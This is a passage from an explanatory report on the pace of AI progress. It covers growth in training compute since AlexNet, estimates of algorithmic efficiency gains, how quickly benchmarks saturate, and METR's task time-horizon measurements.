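| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 740 million |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 billion |

Grok 4 comes from Elon Musk's company xAI, and Epoch AI's estimate for it is the highest it has published. The calculation from AlexNet to Grok 4 goes as follows:

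growth = (5.0 × 10²⁶) / (4.7 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 1.06 billion

doublings = log₂(1.06 billion) ≈ 30

doubling time = 153 months / 30 ≈ 5.1 months

Compute grew about fivefold a year over 153 months. At the pace of Moore's law, it would have grown about 84-fold in that time.

Errors in the estimates matter little over such a long period. If Grok 4 used half or twice as much compute as estimated, the number of doublings changes by one and the doubling time stays between 4.9 and 5.3 months. Even if both estimates are wrong by a factor of three, in opposite directions, the doubling time stays between 4.6 and 5.7 months.

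The end date matters more. If the record had kept growing fivefold a year, it would have passed 4 × 10²⁷ operations by November 2026, but Epoch AI's summary for 2026 still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run. If nobody has trained anything larger, the doubling time since AlexNet is now about 5.7 months. Companies may instead have trained larger models without disclosing enough for anyone to estimate the computing used. Published figures don't show which is true, so the growth rate for the past year is much less certain than the rate up to mid-2025.

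### Why GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI used to increase training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT model. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations to continue this trend. Epoch AI argues in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that GPT-5 probably used less compute than even GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

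The explanation lies in how developers divide compute between two stages of training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Post-training, which follows, includes the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New reasoning methods then made post-training far more productive. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now reach the same performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same post-training budget. Epoch AI calls this tenfold saving a rough estimate based on limited data.

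OpenAI could in principle have applied these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required many more experiments and a larger set of specially prepared training problems. The company was also under pressure from competitors, especially Anthropic, whose models were better at programming.

Epoch AI thinks the dip will be temporary. By one estimate, post-training compute is growing tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pre-training compute, it would match pre-training compute in eight months. After that, a company could sustain that growth only by increasing its total budget.

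Meanwhile, OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development, which includes experiments as well as final runs, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. The compute used in the final run was once a decent guide to a company's total effort, but it has become less reliable. It is also getting harder to define. If a company uses a large model to write training data for a small one, it isn't obvious whether the small model's total should include the compute that trained the large one.

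### Faster chips, more chips and longer runs

The formula based on chip time also shows where the billionfold growth since AlexNet came from. An H100, the Nvidia chip that developers often use as a standard unit, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training. For illustration, we can assume that Grok 4 trained for 100 days on H100s, with the same utilisation as AlexNet.

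| Source of growth | AlexNet | Grok 4, illustrative | Growth | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of each chip | 1.58 × 10¹² per second | 10¹⁵ per second | 630 times | 9.3 |
| Length of the run | 5.5 days | 100 days | 18 times | 4.2 |
| Number of chips | 2 | about 185,000 | 92,000 times | 16.5 |

On these assumptions, more than half of the thirty doublings came from using more chips. Some of the gain in speed came from calculating with shorter, less precise numbers. A longer or shorter run would change the last two rows, but not the order.

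The number of chips used in large experiments grew in steps. Amodei and Hernandez report that most of these experiments used one to eight graphics chips from 2012 to 2014, and 10 to 100 from 2014 to 2016. Adding more chips beyond that helped little until researchers found better ways to divide the work, such as processing much larger batches of examples at once.

Training runs have become about 1.4 times as long each year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. It attributes about a third of all growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the share is closer to a fifth, because growth factors multiply and their shares must be calculated from logarithms.

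Training compute has grown through both higher spending and cheaper computing. Epoch AI finds that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year, while the performance that a dollar buys in AI chips has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Together these imply 5.2-fold growth a year, close to the measured growth in compute. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for about three quarters of that growth and cheaper computing for a quarter. Higher spending also accounted for most of the growth earlier. *On AI and Compute* cites a finding that compute per dollar was growing 4 to 12 times more slowly than the compute used in the largest experiments.

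### Data centres and capital expenditure

AI supercomputers have grown more slowly than the computing used in training runs. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months, growing 2.5-fold a year, while their power needs doubled every 13 months. Companies made up part of the difference by making each training run last longer. *Largest AI Data Center* shows the largest single site doubling faster, every seven months, but its trend runs from August 2024 to April 2028 and so includes data centres that don't exist yet.

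The largest known site in November 2026 was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million H100 chips. Meta expects its Hyperion site to have more than twice as much by January 2028. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest site in December 2025 could repeat GPT-4's training more than twenty times a month. The Chinese sites that outsiders can assess are much smaller. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia at 7% of Colossus 2's capacity.

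Large runs have also become more common. Eleven models passed 10²³ operations in 2020, and Epoch AI had 81 such models in its dataset by 2024.

Most of the money comes from a few very large companies. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent about $230 billion to $250 billion on buildings and equipment in 2024, depending on whether leases are included. The total was $410 billion in 2025, and after the first quarter of 2026 they planned about $725 billion for that year, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. If they follow that plan, the total will have roughly tripled in two years, doubling about every 15 months. Not all of this spending pays for AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses and all four companies have other uses for computers.

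The computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. The computing power used to train the most advanced models can grow faster than this for a while because a few developers are taking a larger share of the chips.

### Researchers and papers

There is no census of AI researchers, and the job is hard to define, so most people count papers instead. Stanford's *AI Index* for 2025 counted about 102,000 AI publications in 2013 and 242,000 in 2023, a doubling time of about eight years. Submissions to NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, doubled about every three and a half years, from about 1,500 in 2012 to about 21,600 in 2025.

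Both counts are rough. Some of the growth comes from scientists in other fields who started to use neural networks, and companies have reasons not to publish their best results. But compute grew so much faster that bad counting can't explain the difference. The AlexNet paper had three authors and the GPT-3 paper had 31, a tenfold increase, while the compute used to train the models grew 660,000-fold.

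### What growth in inputs can tell us

Computing power, money and staff measure the effort going into AI rather than how much the systems have improved. Suppose each equal step in ability takes ten times as much compute as the last. A field that increases its compute tenfold every year then advances at a steady one step a year. If it can only double its compute each year, the next step takes more than three years.

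For this reason, the same numbers can support opposite conclusions. Amodei and Hernandez took the 3.4-month doubling as a reason to prepare for much more capable systems. Ben Garfinkel, in a guest post for the research group AI Impacts, pointed out that one could just as easily read the same trend pessimistically. If the progress of those years required 300,000 times as much compute, each unit of compute contributed very little, and progress would slow once budgets stopped growing.

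Garfinkel's point is sound as far as it goes, but compute does affect ability. OpenAI noted in 2018 that more compute led fairly predictably to better results within many kinds of task. However, nobody can tell from the amount of compute how large the improvement is. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, the largest training runs grew far faster than those of the best models, most of which used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used nearly three times GPT-4's compute and did not clearly outperform the best models from competing companies.

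Some of the most valuable research used little compute even for its time. The original Transformer took about 7.4 × 10¹⁸ operations to train in 2017, about 1/900 of the compute Google's translation system had used the year before. A chart of the largest training runs would leave it out, even though GPT-3 and its successors use the same basic design. Better methods also let developers get more from the same compute, so the input figures understate the progress those methods bring.

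### What could slow the growth

People began predicting that the growth would soon become unaffordable almost as soon as it was measured. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) questioned how long experiments could keep growing at the rate OpenAI had just reported. Growth did slow from that rate, but the largest runs still grew more than a thousandfold over the next seven years.

Electricity is one constraint on growth. The largest data centres now need nearly a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes. If that demand doubles every 13 months, a single site would need about 14 gigawatts by the end of 2030. Companies can spread a training run over several sites, but this doesn't reduce the total demand. A gigawatt data centre already takes about two years to build.

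Memory also limits computing power. An AI chip can only work as fast as data reaches it, so manufacturers package it with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which only a few companies make. A shortage of that memory can delay finished chips even when processor factories have spare capacity. Memory also limits how much of a model fits on one chip, so engineers have to split large models across many chips, which then spend time exchanging data.

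Training runs can't keep getting longer either. Chips and methods keep improving, so a company planning a very long run would do better to start later and use better ones. Epoch AI estimates that this applies to runs longer than about nine months, and expects frontier runs to reach that length around 2027, with a range of 2025 to 2029. If runs then stop getting longer and nothing else changes, growth in training compute would fall from 5 times a year to about 3.6 times.

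Money is probably the tightest constraint. In 2018 OpenAI noted that the world spent about $1 trillion a year on computer hardware and concluded that absolute limits were far away. Epoch AI reports that capital expenditure on AI alone is now approaching that amount. It adds that once the leading developers use most of the world's AI chips, they can't expand faster than total chip production grows, and that speeding up production from here would take dramatic economic changes.

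Even so, its *Trends in AI* page says current trends seem set to continue through 2030. This is hard to believe for training costs. Grok 4 cost about $500 million to train, and if costs keep growing 3.5-fold a year, the equivalent run in mid-2030 would cost about $260 billion. That is more than a third of what the four large companies planned to spend on all their buildings and equipment in 2026.

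## How much progress came from better methods?

If developers can't keep increasing training compute fivefold a year, they will depend more on better methods. Algorithmic efficiency measures how much these methods help. If a new method matches an old system's score with half the training compute, efficiency has doubled. Most estimates also count the effect of better training data, so the name is slightly misleading.

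Effective compute combines the growth in computing power with the gain from methods:

effective compute = training compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year

If training compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency grows threefold, effective compute grows 12-fold a year. It doubles every 3.3 months, while training compute alone doubles every 6 months. After two years, a developer uses 16 times as much compute, with methods that are nine times as efficient. Getting the same result with the original methods would take 144 times the original compute.

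Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, estimated how much one would have had to scale up the methods of 2012, with more data and some tuning but no better ideas, to match the systems of 2018. They multiplied the 300,000-fold growth in compute that OpenAI had reported by a 25-fold gain in efficiency, which gave a factor of 7.5 million. They called this calculation speculative, and the 300,000-fold figure comes from the estimate for AlphaGo Zero that is now in doubt.

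Multiplying the two gains also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. On a chart of performance against the logarithm of training compute, where each method is a straight line, the better method's line lies further to the left. A single number describes the saving only if the two lines are parallel. If the better method's line is steeper, the proportion saved grows with the size of the training run.

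### Retraining to a fixed score

Hernandez and Brown retrained AlexNet, an image recognition network from 2012, and calculated how many operations it took to train later networks to the same accuracy. AlexNet's top five guesses included the right label for 79.1% of the ImageNet test images. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, reached that level with 1/44 as many operations. It needed about 1/22 as many passes through the training images, and each pass took half as many operations. Training efficiency therefore doubled every 16 months, or grew 1.7-fold a year. Moore's law would have given an 11-fold gain over the same period.

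This method doesn't require a theory of how performance depends on compute, but small choices affect the answer. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data. If its makers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Hernandez and Brown also changed how the corrections shrank during training for every network except AlexNet. This minor change often raised a newer network's measured efficiency two- to fourfold.

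The rate of improvement also varies between tasks. In translation, the 2017 Transformer needed 1/61 of the compute to match a 2014 system, so efficiency doubled every six months.

Hernandez and Brown think their approach understates progress, because it measures only gains made after some system has reached the chosen score. AlexNet recognised images better than any earlier program, and the 44-fold figure does not include that advance. They suggest that such advances might add another factor of 100 or more, though they did not measure this.

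### Fitting a formula to published systems

Retraining old and new systems at the scale of today's largest models would be very expensive, but researchers can instead use published results to estimate how much better newer systems are than older ones of the same size. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) did this for ImageNet in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*. They found that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months, which includes the 16 months found by retraining. They estimated that better methods contributed about as much as additional compute.

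Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied the approach to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They judged each model by how well it predicted the next word in standard texts, and started from a formula for its error L:

L = A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training text, and A, B, α and β are constants estimated from the data. The researchers represented better methods by multiplying N and D by factors that grow exponentially with a model's publication date. A model from 2020 therefore counts as larger than a model from 2015 with the same number of weights.

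The fit implied that compute requirements halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. They therefore fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, which people usually round to 3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study's range of 2 to 6.

Ho and colleagues extrapolated this progress to a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, but the largest gain they observed was less than half that. They also had trouble separating the effects of methods and compute, because newer models usually had both better methods and more compute.

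Anson Ho, who led the study, has since criticised its formula in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* for treating all developers at a given date as equally skilled, which is clearly false. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the estimate. With updated data, the estimate's 95% interval is 1.5 to 64 times a year.

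### Why newer estimates are higher

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used scores from 38 benchmarks to give each model a single capability score, C. They related it to training compute, F:

C = k log F + b

Here k is how much capability rises with more compute, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from comparing models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, because models of the same generation differ in size but share their methods and data. On average, k was 0.168. For the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so better methods cut the compute needed for the same capability by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

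The answer depends heavily on k, and the estimate uses only four models from each generation. The estimated saving is 5 times a year for the first generation, 4 for the second and 20 for Llama 3.1. Llama 3.1 has a lower k, meaning extra compute appears to help less, so the formula attributes more of the improvement to methods. Across the three generations, the 95% intervals run from 1 to 50 times a year.

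The highest estimates measure how quickly other developers catch up. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, examined models from 2023 to 2025. For each of several scores on a combined index of ten benchmarks, the team tracked the smallest amount of compute that had produced a model with at least that score. That amount fell 16-fold a year by the median of these trends, and about 60-fold by a weighted average. The team's overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

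Catching up is easier than leading, partly because developers can train a small model on a larger one's outputs, a method called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of its training compute. This saving is possible only after someone has trained the large model.

The individual trends also vary too much to support a precise figure. In *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, they range from 2-fold a year at one score to about 30,000-fold at another, and some are based on only two models. Short gaps between releases cause some of the extreme rates. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and, by one estimate, a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold reduction happened every month, efficiency would grow about 244 million-fold (5¹²) a year.

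Ho's best guess in the Epoch AI article is about a tenfold gain per year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. He adds that his estimate might change from day to day. Other researchers still use the older halving times of 8.4 and nine months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses them because the studies behind them cover about a decade and count operations directly.

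### Do the gains appear only at large scale?

A tenfold efficiency gain every year is hard to reconcile with what developers changed. Epoch AI compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet the two models have fairly similar designs.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) replaced the modern components of a small Transformer with older ones, one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same error. Most of the modern components reduced compute by less than a factor of two. The separate reductions, including that from switching from LSTM to Transformer, multiply to 21.7-fold, but all the changes together reduced compute only 7.9-fold. Even after adding other researchers' estimates for changes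 they did not test, they could explain a gain of less than 100-fold at small scale.

The gain was much larger when they compared bigger training runs. To reach a fairly high error, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer. To reach a lower one, which takes a bigger run, it needed 29 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues extended the two lines to 1.3 × 10²² operations, typical of notable models in 2023, and got a 352-fold advantage. Another 3.7-fold came from Chinchilla scaling, a rule under which developers increase model size and training text in equal proportion. All the other changes contributed 2.6-fold:

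352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

The measured gain from better methods was about 2.1 times a year from 2012 to 2023. On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling account for 88% of it. Developers may therefore have got most of that gain by putting more compute into these two inventions, and little of it from a steady supply of new ones.

If so, the annual rate depends on which old method is used for comparison. A mixture-of-experts model uses only part of its network on each word, so it needs roughly half the compute of an ordinary Transformer at any scale. A series of ever larger models of this kind therefore doesn't become more efficient relative to ordinary Transformers, but its efficiency relative to LSTMs grows 63% a year, because the Transformer's lead over the LSTM widens as the models grow.

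The 2023 figure is the weak point because it extrapolates more than 100,000-fold beyond the LSTM experiments, which used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale Transformers, and LSTMs might do better if they had received the same effort.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) examined published scores since late 2022 and found no statistically significant change in how strongly they rise with compute. This need not contradict Gundlach and colleagues, who also found in experiments that changes to the Transformer after 2017 barely affected the slope of its line. Nearly all large language models were Transformers by late 2022.

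In a review described in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team concluded that researchers needed large amounts of compute to develop the biggest advances in methods and confirm that they worked.

### Better methods or better data?

Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that most of the measured gain comes from better training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this at small scale. They took one published training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models with the different combinations of recipe and text. With 10¹⁹ operations, the newest text gave a 12-fold saving over the oldest, and the newest recipe a 3.7-fold saving.

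The 2019 collection contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. By 2025, developers could start with copies of much of the web and use a trained program to select the pages most likely to improve a model.

Here too, the combined gain was smaller than the product of the separate gains. The newest text and recipe together improved efficiency about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57 times a year, whereas multiplying their separate gains would give 44-fold. Patel and Han used mostly easy multiple-choice tests, and they expect data selection to matter less for larger models, which can learn from more text of mixed quality.

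### Improvements that disappeared on re-testing

A comparison between an old method and a new one is fair only if researchers tune both equally well. Tuning means trying out different settings, such as how much to adjust the weights at each step. Researchers have more reason to do this carefully for a method they invented.

In *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020), Kevin Musgrave, Serge Belongie and Ser-Nam Lim compared methods for image retrieval, in which a program finds pictures similar to a given one. Papers from the previous four years had often claimed more than double the accuracy of methods a decade old. Some had run the new method on a stronger network than the old one, or used the test images to choose settings. When Musgrave and his colleagues gave every method the same network and the same tuning effort, the newer ones were barely better.

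In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019), Maurizio Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues found much the same for programs that recommend films or products. They examined 18 neural methods from leading conferences and could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort. Simple older methods often beat six of the seven. The same year, Steffen Rendle and colleagues at Google showed that a carefully tuned version of a standard older method beat every newer result reported on a popular set of film ratings.

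Some newer methods for language models also lost most or all of their apparent advantage when older ones were tuned well. In 2017 Gábor Melis and colleagues found that well-tuned standard LSTMs outperformed several newer designs. Researchers also long believed that Transformers needed a training procedure called Adam and did much worse with a simpler one, SGD. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which the right settings nearly closed the gap.

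There are still good reasons to think frontier progress is real. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run has a strong interest in checking that its techniques work, and customers notice if the new model is no better than the old one. More directly, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used the same amount of training compute as GPT-3 and did much better on a broad multiple-choice benchmark. Epoch AI calculates that this implies a gain of roughly 2 to 5 times a year.

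Commercial use is still an imperfect check because it tests the finished model, so developers can keep a useless technique if it does no harm. They can also train specifically for well-known benchmarks, which makes their methods look more efficient than they are on other tasks.

### What the estimates can support

The ranges below aren't all of the same kind, and MIRI's applies to its overall estimate of 20.

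| Estimate | Systems | Gain a year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7 | not given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | image recognition, from 2012 | 2.5 | 1.4 to 8 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | language, 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | language, 2012–2023, extrapolated | 2.1 | not given |
| Patel and Han | small language models, 2019–2025 | 1.6 | 1.5 to 1.65 |
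| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | language, up to 2025 | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI | language, catching up, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 | 2 to 200 |

All the central estimates are above the 1.4 times a year of Moore's law, so methods have probably improved faster than chips, at least for developers who train large models. This is less certain for small models. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that at 10¹⁶ operations, better methods may have given only about a 20-fold gain over a decade, compared with 32-fold from Moore's law.

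Effective compute has also grown faster than training compute. If training compute grows 5-fold a year, a 1.5-fold annual efficiency gain makes effective compute grow 7.5-fold a year, doubling about every 4.1 months. A 10-fold annual gain makes it grow 50-fold a year, doubling about every 2.1 months. After ten years the two totals would differ by a factor of about 170 million, so the estimates can support a claim that progress has been rapid, but not a long-range forecast.

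Up to 2023, larger training runs probably contributed more than better methods. Ho and colleagues (2024) attribute 60 to 95% of the improvement in language models to larger models and more data, and the rest to methods. The balance since then is less clear, because capabilities rose in 2025 without much growth in training compute, and none of these estimates includes all the gains from post-training.

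Progress from better methods may also depend partly on growth in compute. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, developers got much of the benefit of better methods only because their training runs kept growing, so slower growth in compute would also reduce the gains from methods.

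## How fast have test results risen?

Researchers mostly use benchmarks to check whether more compute and better methods have produced more capable models. On several recent benchmarks, scores rose from near zero to near 100% in little more than a year. But how quickly scores rise depends on the test as well as the models, so raw scores are a poor guide to how fast the models are improving.

### Why scores follow an S-shaped curve

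Every score has a floor and a ceiling. No model can get more than 100% right, and guessing gets about 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options. Between these limits, the score rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, even if the models improve at a constant pace.

This is easier to see with odds, the number of right answers for every wrong one. A model that gets 80% right has odds of 4 to 1. Suppose the odds quadruple every year.

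| Year | Odds | Score | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 64 | 1.5% | |
| 1 | 1 to 16 | 5.9% | 4 |
| 2 | 1 to 4 | 20% | 14 |
| 3 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 30 |
| 4 | 4 to 1 | 80% | 30 |
| 5 | 16 to 1 | 94.1% | 14 |
| 6 | 64 to 1 | 98.5% | 4 |

Although the underlying pace never changed, someone following only the scores would see little progress in year one, a breakthrough in years three and four, and a plateau in year six.

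For this reason researchers often convert scores to log-odds:

log-odds = log₂(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the share of right answers, and an increase of 1 means that the odds of a right answer have doubled. A rise from 50% to 67% takes the odds from 1 to 2. A rise from 90% to 95% adds only 5 percentage points instead of 17, but it takes the odds from 9 to 19, which slightly more than doubles them. It also halves the number of mistakes, while the rise from 50% to 67% removes only a third of them.

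The conversion stops being useful very close to 100%. The best published error rates on MNIST, a test of recognizing handwritten digits, were 0.23% in 2012 and 0.21% in 2013, a difference of two images in 10,000. Mistakes in the answer key can also make progress seem to stop early. If 3% of the official answers are wrong, a perfect model scores only about 97%.

### From handwritten digits to research mathematics

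| Test | Task | Early score | Later score | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | reading handwritten digits | 99.3% (1998) | 99.79% (2013) | 15 years |
| ImageNet contest | naming objects in photographs | 71.8% (2010) | 97.7% (2017) | 7 years |
| GLUE | nine tasks on short English texts | 70 (April 2018) | 88 (June 2019) | 14 months |
| MMLU | multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 44% (September 2020) | 86% (March 2023) | 30 months |
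| Humanity's Last Exam | expert questions from over 100 fields | 5% (January 2025) | 44% (February 2026) | 13 months |
| ARC-AGI-2 | finding the rule behind patterns of coloured squares | under 5% (March 2025) | 85% (February 2026) | 11 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | research-level mathematics | 5% (July 2025) | 98% (September 2026) | 14 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | learning small games without instructions | 0.5% (March 2026) | 63% (September 2026) | under 6 months |

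The later GLUE score was already above the human average of 87. On MMLU, GPT-4 came within a few points of the test makers' estimate for experts, about 90%, and OpenAI's o1 passed that level in late 2024.

AI systems remain further from a perfect score on Humanity's Last Exam than on the neighbouring tests in the table. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, put the best systems at about 25% in the autumn of 2025. Google reported 44% for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026.

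QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 FrontierMath Tier 4 problems, then solved the only one no AI had solved before. Epoch AI, which runs the test, declared it saturated.

The ARC-AGI-3 result depends on the software around the model. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which makes the test, reports a score of 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra with the foundation's standard software. On the same day, the model scored 99.9% with memory-management features designed by OpenAI. The lower score is better for comparing models because the standard software is the same for every company's model.

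Companies soon stop advertising saturated tests. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists the charts that OpenAI published with GPT-6.2 Astra. They included results for Agents' Last Exam, version 0.1 of the science test Terminal-Bench-Science, and an internal OpenAI test. None of the tests in the table appears in his list, so those charts can't be used to extend any of the table's rows.

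### Do shorter lives mean faster progress?

Kiela and colleagues (2021) noted early, in *Dynabench*, how briefly the newer tests lasted. GLUE's makers had said the methods of the day could not solve it, but models saturated it within a year. *Dynatask* (2022) reports that MNIST, ImageNet and Switchboard, a test of telephone speech, each lasted several years, while the language tests SQuAD, GLUE and SuperGLUE each lasted about a year.

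Six well-known tests are a small sample. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) covers 3,765 benchmarks for images and language. Scores on a large share of them quickly approached saturation, often in unpredictable bursts. Many others were never widely used. An unused test can't become saturated, so how long a test remains useful depends partly on how many people are trying to beat it.

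How soon models match people on a test also depends on where they start. On GLUE they started 17 points below people, a fairly small gap. Kiela and colleagues drew a chart that sets the first result on every test to −1 and human performance to 0, so it doesn't show whether models started just below the human level or far below it.

Some test makers also choose questions because current models fail them. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that Humanity's Last Exam was built this way. Some of those failures will have been bad luck, so a new model with the same ability scores higher on the chosen questions because it makes somewhat different mistakes. This could explain a few points of the early rise, but hardly a rise to 44%.

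Developers can also train models for the kind of question a test contains, especially since most benchmarks consist of problems with checkable answers, which suit reinforcement learning. A high score can then be a poor guide to how well a model does other work. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives the example of 2018, when language models beat people on a reading comprehension test but were still useless for most tasks.

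Still, a favourable starting point can't explain the newest results. FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3 both started near zero. So did the original ARC-AGI puzzles of 2019, but AI systems didn't do well on those until five years later, when an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% in December 2024. The recent tests left at least as much room for improvement, and AI systems made most of that improvement much sooner.

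The odds of a correct answer doubled about every 20 months on ImageNet, every 10 months on MMLU and every six weeks on FrontierMath Tier 4. These rates depend partly on how much the questions within each test differ in difficulty. A small improvement takes models from failing nearly everything to passing nearly everything if the questions are about equally hard, but adds only a few points if they range from very easy to very hard. So the short useful lives of recent tests are evidence that progress was fast, but they don't show how many times faster it was. Researchers need one scale that covers many tests to measure that.

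### METR's time horizon

The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. Kwa and colleagues at METR assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about 9 minutes, and converting a data file by working out the rules from examples takes 56 minutes. One of the longer tasks, speeding up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30, takes about 8 hours.

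METR timed professionals, who had about five years' experience on average, as they attempted most of the tasks. Each task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no usable timings.

AI agents then tried each task about eight times. For each agent, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve that relates its chance of success to the task's length:

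probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the agent's time horizon and β measures how steeply the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and the probability is 50%. For example, if h is 60 minutes and β is 0.86, with natural logarithms, the curve gives the agent an 80% chance of success on a 12-minute task, 50% on an hour-long one and 20% on a five-hour one.

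The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the agent works on them. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
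| o3 | April 2025 | 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours |

The GPT-2 and o3 figures come from Kwa and colleagues. The figures for GPT-3.5, GPT-4, o1 and GPT-5 come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* also lists figures for GPT-4, o1 and GPT-5, taken from METR's data file.

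Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon for models from 2019 to early 2025. They found that the horizon doubled every 207 days (95% interval: 166 to 240 days), or grew about 3.4-fold a year. From GPT-2 to o3, it grew 3,300-fold in 74 months, doubling every 193 days. This is slightly faster than the fitted rate because o3 lies above the line.

They trust this slope more than any single model's horizon. Tasks that take people equally long can differ widely in difficulty for an AI, so a suite with tasks that happen to be easy for AI raises every model's horizon together. The estimates also change when the suite does. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a larger suite of 228 tasks, and GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 2 hours and 17 minutes to about 3 hours, although the model is the same.

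A more basic problem is that a tenfold increase in the time a task takes people doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems. They used the data to determine how difficulty rises with human time, instead of assuming a straight line. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty barely rose. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Most of the rise from GPT-4 to o1 falls in this easier range, so it probably represents a smaller gain than the tenfold figure suggests. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizons grew exponentially.

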